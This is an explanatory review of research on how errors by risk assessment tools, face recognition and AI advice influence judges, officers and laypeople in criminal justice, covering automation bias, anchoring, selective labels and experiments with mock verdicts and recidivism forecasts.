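# How AI errors influence human judgement in criminal justice

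## What counts as catching or following an algorithm's error

Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services use software to help decide whom to investigate, hold, release or supervise closely. A person usually makes the final decision, and some laws now require this. This works only if that person notices when the software is wrong and accepts its output when it is right. Researchers have tested whether people do this, and their studies use a few terms in fairly strict senses.

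Most of the research concerns risk assessment tools, which are formulas or models that turn facts about a person into a score for the chance that he or she will miss court, face a new arrest or reoffend. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one before trial. Two American tools appear often in the studies, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS. The PSA scores the risk of missed court dates and new arrests from age and criminal history. COMPAS, a commercial product, gives a reoffending score from 1 to 10. In England and Wales, probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines answers to set questions into scores that the officer weighs alongside professional judgement.

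Most of these tools are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods and few use advanced machine learning. The PSA, for example, adds up points for nine factors. COMPAS is harder to classify because its owner keeps the code secret. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) classes it as machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to reconstructions that look like an ordinary weighted sum.

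A score often comes with a recommendation, the action that the tool or its guidelines suggest for that score, such as release without cash bail. A judge, parole board or probation officer then decides. Face recognition software compares an image of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns a list of similar faces, and a detective or examiner decides whether the suspect is among them. Language models draft police reports and court filings, which an officer or lawyer is supposed to read before signing. In all these settings, an override is a human decision that departs from the tool's score or recommendation. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the tool's output, whether or not the output was right.

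### Wrong forecasts, faulty calculations and false facts

Suppose a tool puts a man's chance of rearrest at 20 per cent, a judge releases him, and the police arrest him a month later. The tool may still have worked as intended. If the score is accurate, the police will rearrest about 20 of every 100 people who receive it, and this man was one of the 20.

Once a cut-off sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk", the tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is someone the tool flags who would not have offended. A false negative is someone it does not flag who does offend. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the mix is partly a choice. Kent and colleagues describe how the designers of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England used from 2018 to 2021, accepted more false positives ("cautious errors") to have fewer false negatives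 ("dangerous errors"). The terms also apply to face recognition, where a false positive is a match to someone who is not the suspect.

A fault in the software or its data can be checked against existing evidence. If a programmer copies the wrong weight into the formula, or a clerk enters another man's convictions, the score will differ from the one the tool's own rules would give. Anyone with the file and the formula could quickly recalculate it. Software can also produce a false statement about a past fact. For example, a face search may return a man who was in another city on the day of the robbery, or a drafted report may contain a sentence that nobody spoke. Phone records or the recording can reveal these errors.

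A reviewer can check a calculation or a statement of fact at the time of decision, but not a forecast, because the outcome is not yet known. A judge may still have good reason to disagree with a score, since she sees things that the tool does not take in, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). But her own view is also a forecast, and she will find out only later, if at all, whether it was right.

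Checking a calculation is also harder in practice than in principle. Kent and colleagues note that agencies often deploy these tools where few staff, if any, have the expertise to see that a model has stopped working as intended. If only a statistician could find a fault, missing it is weak evidence that a probation officer was inattentive. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes a sensible standard, under which contradicting evidence counts as accessible if a person with the expertise proper to the role could recognise it as contradicting without unreasonable time or effort.

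### How often risk tools are right

Studies usually report a risk tool's accuracy as its AUC, or "area under the curve". *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks such a pair correctly about seven times in ten.

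Researchers prefer this to the simple share of correct predictions because that share can mislead. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts no reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time but is useless.

Systematic reviews put most tools somewhat above the coin toss and well short of perfection:

| Stage | Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before trial | Six tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
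| Sentencing | 16 independent studies, each with more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Policing | 28 tools in 29 studies, pooled by outcome | 0.64 to 0.73 |

The sentencing figures come from Fazel and colleagues. The policing figures come from Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, who found the weakest results, 0.64, for violence between partners. The pretrial range comes from Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, as reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The pretrial review describes its findings as typically "good to excellent", while Ryland and colleagues call the same range poor to moderate. These adjectives have no agreed scale, so the numbers are a better guide.

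An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, not whether a "20 per cent" score corresponds to 20 reoffenders in 100, which statisticians call calibration. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. Most studies also omitted the rates of false positives and false negatives, which matter more than the AUC to a person in custody. "Reoffending" in this research usually means a recorded arrest or conviction, so it excludes unreported crimes.

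Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements and found that, on average, tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people who judged without a structured method. This does not settle how well people predict offending when they have both the tool's score and other information, as judges usually do.

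### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues recount the classic demonstration, a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

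The contradicting instruments are essential to the definition. A pilot who follows bad advice with nothing to warn him is unlucky, and so is a judge who follows a score that later proves wrong. The term is therefore hard to apply to risk scores, since the judge often has nothing comparable to check the score against. It fits a detective much better. If he arrests the man at the top of a face recognition list despite an alibi in the file, he makes what psychologists call an error of commission, because he acts on a wrong output. An officer makes an error of omission if he takes no action over a threat because the tool gave no warning, although the victim's statement describes the threat in detail.

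Over-reliance, a broader term, means following wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A probation officer can distrust a tool and still follow it because her manager expects her to. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Psychologists have documented this as "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a program err sometimes discard its advice even when the program outperforms them.

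Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first figure or answer a person sees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments that found it in professional judges. Unlike automation bias, it does not require that the figure come from a machine or that the person accept it. A judge who sees a score of 9, thinks it too high and settles on 7 has overridden the tool, but she might have settled on 4 if she had not seen the score. Counting overrides would miss the score's influence on her. To detect it, a researcher needs either a comparison group that did not see the score or a record of what the same person thought before seeing it.

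In a medical experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times. Without the unassisted estimates, all 67 would have looked like ordinary agreement with the AI.

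### A mental shortcut or misplaced trust

Psychologists disagree about why automation bias happens (Jovchevski et al., 2026). One explanation is that people use a mental shortcut, saving effort by accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence, even if they don't think the machine is especially clever. The other is that people misplace their trust, believing the system is more capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions both explanations but doesn't favour either.

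Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the "weak" kind, which they regard as negligence, the person never looks at the contradicting evidence. In the "strong" kind, which they attribute to excessive trust, the person looks at the evidence, sees that it conflicts with the machine's output, and follows the machine anyway.

The paper argues that trust in a system is misplaced when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person is of their own judgement. This answers the objection that the strong kind of bias may not be a bias at all, since someone who doubts their own judgement and has seen the system do well may be quite reasonable to defer to it. The paper also cites a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged that a stranger was very likely not to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they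 got no advice and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

That is decent evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement because a machine advised otherwise. It is weaker evidence about judges, who decide hundreds of similar cases and can be held accountable for them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the literature as inconclusive on whether inexperience, workload, trust and interface design consistently make the bias worse.

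The dispute still has practical consequences. A detective who never opened the alibi file needs time to read it, and perhaps a rule requiring him to, whereas one who read the alibi and believed the match anyway needs to learn how often the software is wrong.

### Why the agreement rate can mislead

Agencies and researchers often report how frequently staff accept a tool's output because that figure is easy to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well staff catch the tool's errors. In a made-up example, a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is right in 700. Two reviewers each override 100 answers, so both have a 90% acceptance rate. One picks the cases at random, so about 30 of the overrides correct an error and about 70 make a right answer wrong. The other overrides only errors and so corrects 100 of them.

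| | Overrides at random | Overrides only errors | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors followed | 270 | 200 | 300 |
| Right in the end | 660 | 800 | 700 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Both reviewers agree with the tool 90 per cent of the time, but the excellent reviewer ends up with 140 more right answers than the one who overrides at random. The agreement rate alone is therefore not evidence of deference or vigilance. The random overrider does worse than a reviewer who signs everything unread. The excellent reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one, but still follows two-thirds of the tool's errors.

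With yes-or-no answers, the final number of right decisions is the tool's own 700, plus the errors the reviewer corrects, minus the right answers she changes to wrong ones. Overriding therefore helps only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrode. Since this tool errs in 30 per cent of cases, she has to be considerably better than chance at spotting its errors. To judge a reviewer properly, one needs to know both the share of the tool's errors that she corrected and the share of its right answers that she made wrong, and somebody has to know which answers were errors to calculate either.

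### Outcomes that nobody sees

For bail and parole, that knowledge is often missing. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether he comes back and whether the police arrest him again. But nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done outside. Because of this gap, known as the selective labels problem, nobody can check directly whether detaining him was a mistake.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates this with the example of a lender he once advised. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved an application that the AI would have refused, but not when they had refused one that the AI would have approved, because no loan had been made.

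The uncertainty left by the missing outcomes can be calculated. Suppose the tool in the example above recommends release or detention, and 60 of a judge's 100 overrides are detentions against a recommendation to release. The other 40 are releases against a recommendation to detain. Of those 40 people, 25 do not offend and 15 do, so the judge gains ten right answers over the tool. We cannot observe whether the 60 detained people would have offended if released. She gains another 60 right answers if all of them would have, and loses 60 if none would have. Her overrides have therefore produced anything from 50 fewer right answers than the tool to 70 more. The width of that range, 120, is twice the number of unseen cases, as in D'Amour's formula when both kinds of mistake count equally.

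The outcomes of released people with the same score can't reliably fill the gap. The judge may have detained the 60 because of something that no database records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, which would make them different from the people who were released.

Researchers can partly get around this. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behaviour of people whom only the lenient judges release gives some idea of how the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used this method. The method provides no such evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so the researchers tried various assumptions about them. A trial that gives the score to some judges and not others can measure how much the score changes the quality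 of decisions, but not exactly how well the tool would do alone.

The problem mostly does not arise with face matches and drafted reports. The truth about a past event does not depend on what the detective decides, though someone still has to establish it.

### Reasons other than risk

A judge may also depart from a score while accepting that it is accurate. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. A sentence ordinarily has to reflect the gravity of the crime and the need to deter others, so a judge may imprison a low-risk offender for a grave crime without thinking the score mistaken. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of rearrest may also decide differently because one is more concerned about needless detention and the other about preventable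 crime. A researcher who treats every decision as a forecast will count such overrides as errors of prediction, which is an example of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the "omitted payoff" problem.

The gap between what a risk tool predicts and what a judge weighs can be smaller at bail hearings, where some jurisdictions allow judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. This gap also makes frequent overrides ambiguous evidence, including for Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that judges do not seem to over-rely on these tools.

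People can also agree with an algorithm for other reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find tools like COMPAS particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

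## Mock verdicts with planted AI errors

Experimenters can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by inventing the cases and deciding in advance which answers are right. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this with criminal accusations in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked people to judge defendants from witness statements, with support from a supposed AI system that was wrong in a third of the cases. The system was fictitious, and the researchers set its ratings themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

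They were mainly interested in the order of events. In many public agencies, the software gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it without recording a view of her own. The researchers suspected that the software's assessment anchors people's judgement, and that people would resist errors better if they had to commit to their own view first. Green and Chen (2019) had provided some support for this by finding that laypeople predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a forecast before seeing a risk score.

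### What the participants did

Each case began with a short description of a homicide, a threat or a trespass, followed by several witness statements. Earlier readers had rated how strongly the statements suggested guilt or innocence, and the statements in each case either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence.

One screen showed the AI's rating of the probability of guilt, either high or low, and two buttons, "confirm" and "modify". Anyone who clicked "modify" chose a high, medium or low probability from a list. The researchers copied this layout from RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Participants gave their own judgement of the defendant's guilt on a separate screen that didn't show the AI's rating.

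The study randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. The AI-first group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own final judgement. The judge-first group gave their own judgement from the statements alone, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it as their final verdict.

Suppose the witnesses clear a man of homicide, but the AI rates his probability of guilt as high. The accurate answer is "low". A participant who answers "high" has followed the AI's error, and "medium" also counts as inaccurate.

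### Three cases, the last one wrong

In the first experiment, 150 participants in Spain each judged three cases. The AI was right in the first two and wrong in the third. The researchers did not tell the participants how often it was wrong.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judge-first (74 people) | AI-first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate in their own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Accurate when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
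| Endorsed the AI's error | 10 people | 15 people |

People who had already seen the wrong rating were little more than half as likely to judge the case accurately as those who judged it first, although both groups had read the same kind of evidence and the rating was no longer on the screen. The judge-first group lost most of this advantage once it also saw the AI's rating. Its accuracy was then 43.2 per cent, against 34.2 per cent in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 49 people in the judge-first group who had initially been accurate, at least 17 abandoned the right answer.

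Seeing the AI's rating first helped when the AI was right. In the AI-first group, 63.2 per cent accurately judged both cases the AI rated correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of the judge-first group. If success on one case did not depend on success on the other, accuracy per case was about 79 per cent in the AI-first group and 59 per cent in the judge-first group. Average accuracy over all three cases would then be about 65 per cent for the AI-first group, and about 62 per cent for the judge-first group before it saw each rating. This rough calculation suggests that the AI's correct ratings improved accuracy in this experiment about as much as its single error reduced it.

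### Few followed the AI, but most were inaccurate

Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7 per cent) endorsed the AI's error, but only 58 gave the accurate answer while they could see the AI's rating. The other 67, almost half, must have chosen "medium".

Agudo and colleagues kept the "medium" option partly to detect indecision. Someone who rejects the AI's rating may still not know whether to believe the AI or the witnesses, and "medium" lets her avoid choosing. Counting overrides would hide this indecision, since 83 per cent of participants changed the wrong rating but fewer than half of those changes were to the right one.

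The AI's influence may not account for all 67 of these answers. About a third of the judge-first group had missed the accurate answer before seeing the AI's rating of the case, so some people evidently found the statements less clear than the researchers intended. The button's wording may also have affected the answers, since inviting people to "modify" a high rating could suggest lowering it slightly. Participants who had seen the AI agree with the witnesses twice, and didn't know its error rate, also had some reason to treat its rating as evidence.

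The consequences of a "medium" answer depend on how it is used. In a criminal trial, doubt should lead to an acquittal, so a juror who moves to a medium answer may free a guilty person but should not convict an innocent one. In a prison, a medium rating may bring restrictions that a low one would not.

AI advice can also make people less hesitant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which advice made participants much less willing to suspend judgement, even when it was wrong. In one comparison, participants with no money at stake suspended judgement about 35 per cent of the time without advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. The two findings may be compatible, because a person who has no answer can adopt the AI's, whereas the mock jurors already had evidence that contradicted the AI's answer, and "medium" was a compromise between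 that answer and the evidence.

### Nine cases and a finer scale

Agudo and colleagues preregistered their second experiment and recruited 260 Spanish speakers for it, mostly from Mexico and Spain. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them, though never in the first. The researchers dropped the more ambiguous witness statements, reasoning that if people still made mistakes on easy cases, the problem would be serious.

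Participants now gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt. The "modify" button still offered only high, medium and low.

| Average rating of guilt (0–100) | Judge-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, witnesses suggest innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| AI wrong, witnesses suggest guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| AI right, witnesses suggest innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
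| AI right, witnesses suggest guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Seeing a wrong rating first moved judgements nine or ten points in the wrong direction, and both differences were statistically significant. But the averages stayed well on the correct side of 50, so the typical participant became less sure of the right answer without switching to the wrong one. This is the pattern expected from anchoring.

When the AI was right, seeing its advice first moved ratings only two to four points in the correct direction, and neither difference was significant on its own. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem, while incorrect support does serious harm. Their claim about correct support is a little too strong, because their combined test of the two differences was significant (p = 0.022), which points to a small benefit. Correct advice also had less room to improve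 ratings, because people who judged these cases for themselves were already fairly close to the correct end of the scale.

Compliance was again low and hardly depended on the order. In the AI-first group, 24.2 per cent of participants endorsed at least one of the three errors, compared with 21.1 per cent in the judge-first group. With the AI's rating on the screen, 29.5 per cent of the AI-first group and 31.3 per cent of the judge-first group were accurate on all three cases. Nearly half of all participants never endorsed an error but chose "medium" at least once.

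The accuracy figures understate how often people were right, because a person had to get all three cases right to count as accurate. A group that was right about two-thirds of the time on each case would score around 30 per cent if its mistakes were independent. The second experiment also cannot show how much the late advice reduced the accuracy of the judge-first group, because its members answered on one scale before seeing the AI's advice and on another afterwards. The evidence for that drop comes from a single case in the first experiment.

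### Jurors, students and a missing control group

The participants were laypeople working online. At most 12 of the 150 in the first experiment had worked or studied in justice. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but a judge has legal training and hears argument from both sides. Incentives can matter too, since paying people for accuracy in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* made them more likely to override AI advice and improved their answers.

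Real evidence is also rarely so one-sided. The researchers think more ambiguous statements would probably have raised compliance, so 16.7 per cent is a poor estimate of how often an official would endorse a wrong rating in practice.

Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI throughout, which is another weakness. The judge-first group's initial answers are a reasonable measure of how people judge unaided. But nobody judged the same case twice without advice, so some of the fall from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent could have come from answering again in a different format.

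*Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas* (Álvarez Lafuente, 2025), a later doctoral thesis from the same laboratory at the University of Deusto, repeated the judge-first sequence with 62 psychology students. They read seven statements about an alleged threat and rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 10. They then learned that an algorithm had reached the opposite conclusion, and rated him again. Initially, students who had read incriminating statements gave an average rating of 6.9, and those who had read exculpatory ones gave 4.0. After the algorithm's verdict, both groups moved towards the middle, and the difference between them was no longer significant. This supports the finding that late advice worsens judgements, although this study also lacked a group that rated the defendant twice without seeing an algorithm's verdict.

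In another of the thesis's experiments, with 148 students, some saw the algorithm's verdict first and others saw the witness statements first. They gave a rating after each. The order made no significant difference to their final ratings. Álvarez Lafuente infers that a one-sentence verdict influenced students as much as seven witnesses did. With only 30 to 44 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

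The thesis also tested the effect of a warning about algorithmic error. After rating the defendant with both kinds of information, 111 students read that algorithms make mistakes and that COMPAS, for example, gave Black and Latino prisoners worse ratings. Students whose algorithm had pointed to guilt then moved their ratings back towards the exculpatory statements, while those whose algorithm had pointed to innocence barely changed theirs. Álvarez Lafuente suggests that people are reluctant to raise their estimate of guilt merely because an algorithm might be wrong. The example in the warning may have contributed, since it described an algorithm that was too harsh and gave no reason to doubt a lenient one.

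*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in a simulated medical task, where participants classified tissue samples by their main colour. The AI was wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 they classified with its help. In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's reliability misclassified 29 per cent of those samples, compared with 20 per cent among those who had read that 80 per cent of its recommendations were correct, and 13 per cent among those who had read that 20 per cent were wrong. Only the difference between the last group and the uninformed students was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

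A later experiment in the same paper, in which people sorted samples by colour, included the control group that the mock verdicts lacked. People who worked with the AI made more errors than people who worked alone, even if they had read a warning. Sorting colours is very different from weighing testimony, but the result makes it more plausible that wrong advice, and not just the format of the questions, lowered accuracy in the mock verdicts.

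### Judging first, with the AI as a second opinion

Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first and that the AI then give a second opinion to alert them to possible mistakes. If the two disagree, a human auditor or committee would make the final decision.

The auditor is essential to this plan because a first person who reconsiders after seeing the AI's opinion is in the same position as the judge-first group, which lost most of its advantage. The researchers did not test an auditor. They also report the effect of late advice only for cases where the AI was wrong, so their results cannot show how many human mistakes a correct second opinion would have corrected.

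Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a similar procedure. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this on ten existing datasets by combining judgements that people had made unaided, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the one criminal justice dataset, where laypeople predicted rearrest, the gain was 5.8 points, and 38 per cent of cases needed a second person.

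When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did worse than ordinary advice, by about 12 points across the datasets. People who received ordinary advice and disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent of these disagreements. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 per cent of the time, while people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time.

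Suppose people are right 66 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. When the AI is wrong, both people have to be right to overrule it, which happens 44 per cent of the time (0.66 × 0.66). When the AI is right, only one of them has to be right, which happens 88 per cent of the time. If the AI is right in two-thirds of cases, the overall figure is about 73 per cent, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. But an innocent defendant whom the AI wrongly rates as guilty would have a better chance with one person who never saw the rating, at 66 per cent rather than 44.

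The mock jurors also seem easier to sway, since at most 32 out of 49 kept their correct answer, compared with 80 per cent in the choices that Berger and colleagues analysed. Those choices had only two options, so nobody could move to a middle answer such as "medium". Unlike their second person, the auditor in the Spanish proposal would know that the human and the AI disagreed and could go back to the evidence to find out why.

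## Laypeople predicting reoffending with a risk score

Unlike the mock jurors, people who forecast reoffending have no witness statements to check a score against. Since 2018, several research teams have studied how ordinary people make these forecasts with and without a risk score. Participants are paid a few dollars to read short profiles of real defendants online and predict whether each will be arrested again or miss a court date. The researchers can check every forecast against official records of what happened.

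### Laypeople against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, concluded that the risk tool COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They showed each of 400 people descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. This result challenged the main argument for giving judges a risk tool, which is that it predicts better than they do.

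However, the participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Judges seldom get such feedback, and never immediately. Lin, Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and gave feedback to only some of them. They added three sets of predictions, including one about violent crime among the same Broward County defendants.

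| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest | Arrest for violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last ten answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Defendants who were rearrested | 48% | 11% |

Feedback can explain only a small part of why laypeople did so well in 2018, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it is probably the reason. People without feedback did almost as well on the original task. Feedback made a large difference when reoffending was rare. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told participants how rare it was, but those without feedback still overestimated the risk. They were wrong 40 per cent of the time when only 11 per cent of defendants reoffended, so they must have wrongly flagged about a third or more of those who did not. Feedback gradually corrected this. Overestimating the risk causes far fewer errors when nearly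 half of the defendants reoffend, as in the original task.

COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate at predicting violent crime, but predicting that nobody would commit one would have been just as accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. When the profiles contained only a few strong predictors, such as age and number of past arrests, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as the tools did.

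Participants fell behind the statistical tools when the profiles also described matters such as employment and drug use. In one set of probationers, 9 per cent later went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who went back, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random half. The figure was 74 per cent for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used risk tool, and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model. The extra facts did not make participants' predictions worse, but the model made better use of them.

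Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study disputed the new results, but the two teams' figures for the original cases are nearly the same. The 2018 result seems sound for short profiles and common outcomes, but it generalizes poorly to cases with more information or rarer crimes.

### Changing an answer after seeing the advice

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, studied how people respond when a computer program's prediction differs from one they have already made. They used 50 of the Broward County cases and 103 American participants, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, saw the program's prediction, and then predicted again with the first answer still visible. The researchers built the program to perform about as well as COMPAS and told participants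 that it was right for 68 per cent of defendants. Wisconsin's highest court requires that judges who see a COMPAS score also see warnings about the tool's performance, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača later tested such warnings in a separate experiment.

Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6 per cent), and 340 of those changes were towards the program's answer. The 7.6 per cent figure understates how willing they were to follow the program, because they had already agreed with it 72 per cent of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they adopted its answer 23 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, but it would have been higher if they had copied the program every time.

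The paper does not report whether people changed their answers more often when the advice was right. Readers can estimate this from its published totals if they assume that the program was right about 34 of the 50 defendants.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice before seeing it | 73% | 68% |
| Agreed with the advice after seeing it | 79% | 75% |
| Net share of disagreements that ended in agreement | about a fifth | about a fifth |

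Participants switched to the program's prediction about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Their accuracy improved only because the program was right more often than it was wrong. Of the final answers that repeated one of the program's mistakes, about nine in ten were answers the participant had already given before seeing its prediction, so the advice did not cause most of the shared errors.

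Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that participants departed from the advice more often when COMPAS gave a middling score, and infer that people can sense how reliable the advice is. This pattern may only mean that the same cases are easy for both people and programs.

Whether lenient or harsh advice was more persuasive depends on how one counts. Participants switched to "will not reoffend" 260 times and to "will reoffend" 130 times, which the paper takes as evidence that lenient advice is more persuasive. But participants began with harsher predictions than the program, so they had more chances to switch in the lenient direction. They first predicted reoffending against its advice 1,149 times, and no reoffending against its advice only 309 times. Harsh advice was more persuasive when measured by the share of disagreements it removed, since disagreement with harsh advice fell by 26 per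 cent after participants saw it, and disagreement with lenient advice fell by 18 per cent.

In follow-up experiments, neither feedback after each case nor payment for correct answers made people noticeably more responsive to the advice. But paying people to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed. Each condition had only 20 participants, so moderate effects of feedback or accuracy payments could have gone unnoticed. The effect of paying for agreement is still relevant to public agencies, where staff may have to justify every override to a manager.

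Later evidence suggests that people can sometimes do better at telling good advice from bad. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with an AI deferred to it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Most of those datasets did not involve crime, and people may find it easier to notice an AI's mistake when the answer already exists than when they are predicting whether someone will reoffend.

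### Forecasts in percentages

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a person is. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked participants for a percentage and paid them according to the squared error of their forecasts. This is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 if he does not.

Suppose a participant puts a man's risk of reoffending at 0.3, then raises her forecast to 0.6 after seeing a high risk score. Her squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.36 if he does not reoffend, and falls from 0.49 to 0.16 if he does. Scoring by squared error gives participants a reason to report what they believe. A participant who believes the risk is 0.3 can expect an average squared error of 0.21 if she enters 0.3, and 0.30 if she enters zero.

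Green and Chen used records of felony defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and counted either a new arrest or a missed court date as a violation. Their risk model used five facts about each person and had an AUC of 0.67. The 554 participants each assessed 25 defendants, and a little over half also saw the model's forecasts. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus its squared error, so higher scores are better. People without the model's forecasts averaged 0.756, people with them 0.786, and the model alone 0.807. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the forecasts beat the model on their own set of defendants.

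*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a second 2019 paper by Green and Chen, compared ways of presenting the forecast. In the criminal justice part, 1,156 people each assessed 40 defendants.

| What participants did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Forecast without the model | 0.750 |
| Saw the model's forecast first | 0.774 |
| Forecast, saw the model's forecast, then forecast again | 0.782 |
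| Saw the model's forecast and learned each outcome afterwards | 0.751 |
| Model alone | 0.803 |

Two other versions, one with the model's forecast already filled in and one with an explanation of the forecast, did not differ reliably from the version that only showed it.

Someone who ignored the profiles and entered 50 per cent for every defendant would score exactly 0.750, the same as the average participant who worked without the model. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample violated the terms of their release, so entering 30 per cent every time would score about 0.781. That is slightly better than the participants who saw the model's forecast first, and about as good as the best group.

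Much of the benefit of a risk score in this task may therefore come from learning how common violations are. The group that forecast twice provides some support for this. Even its first forecasts, which people made before seeing the model's number for each defendant, averaged 0.772, so participants had apparently learned something from the model's forecasts for earlier defendants.

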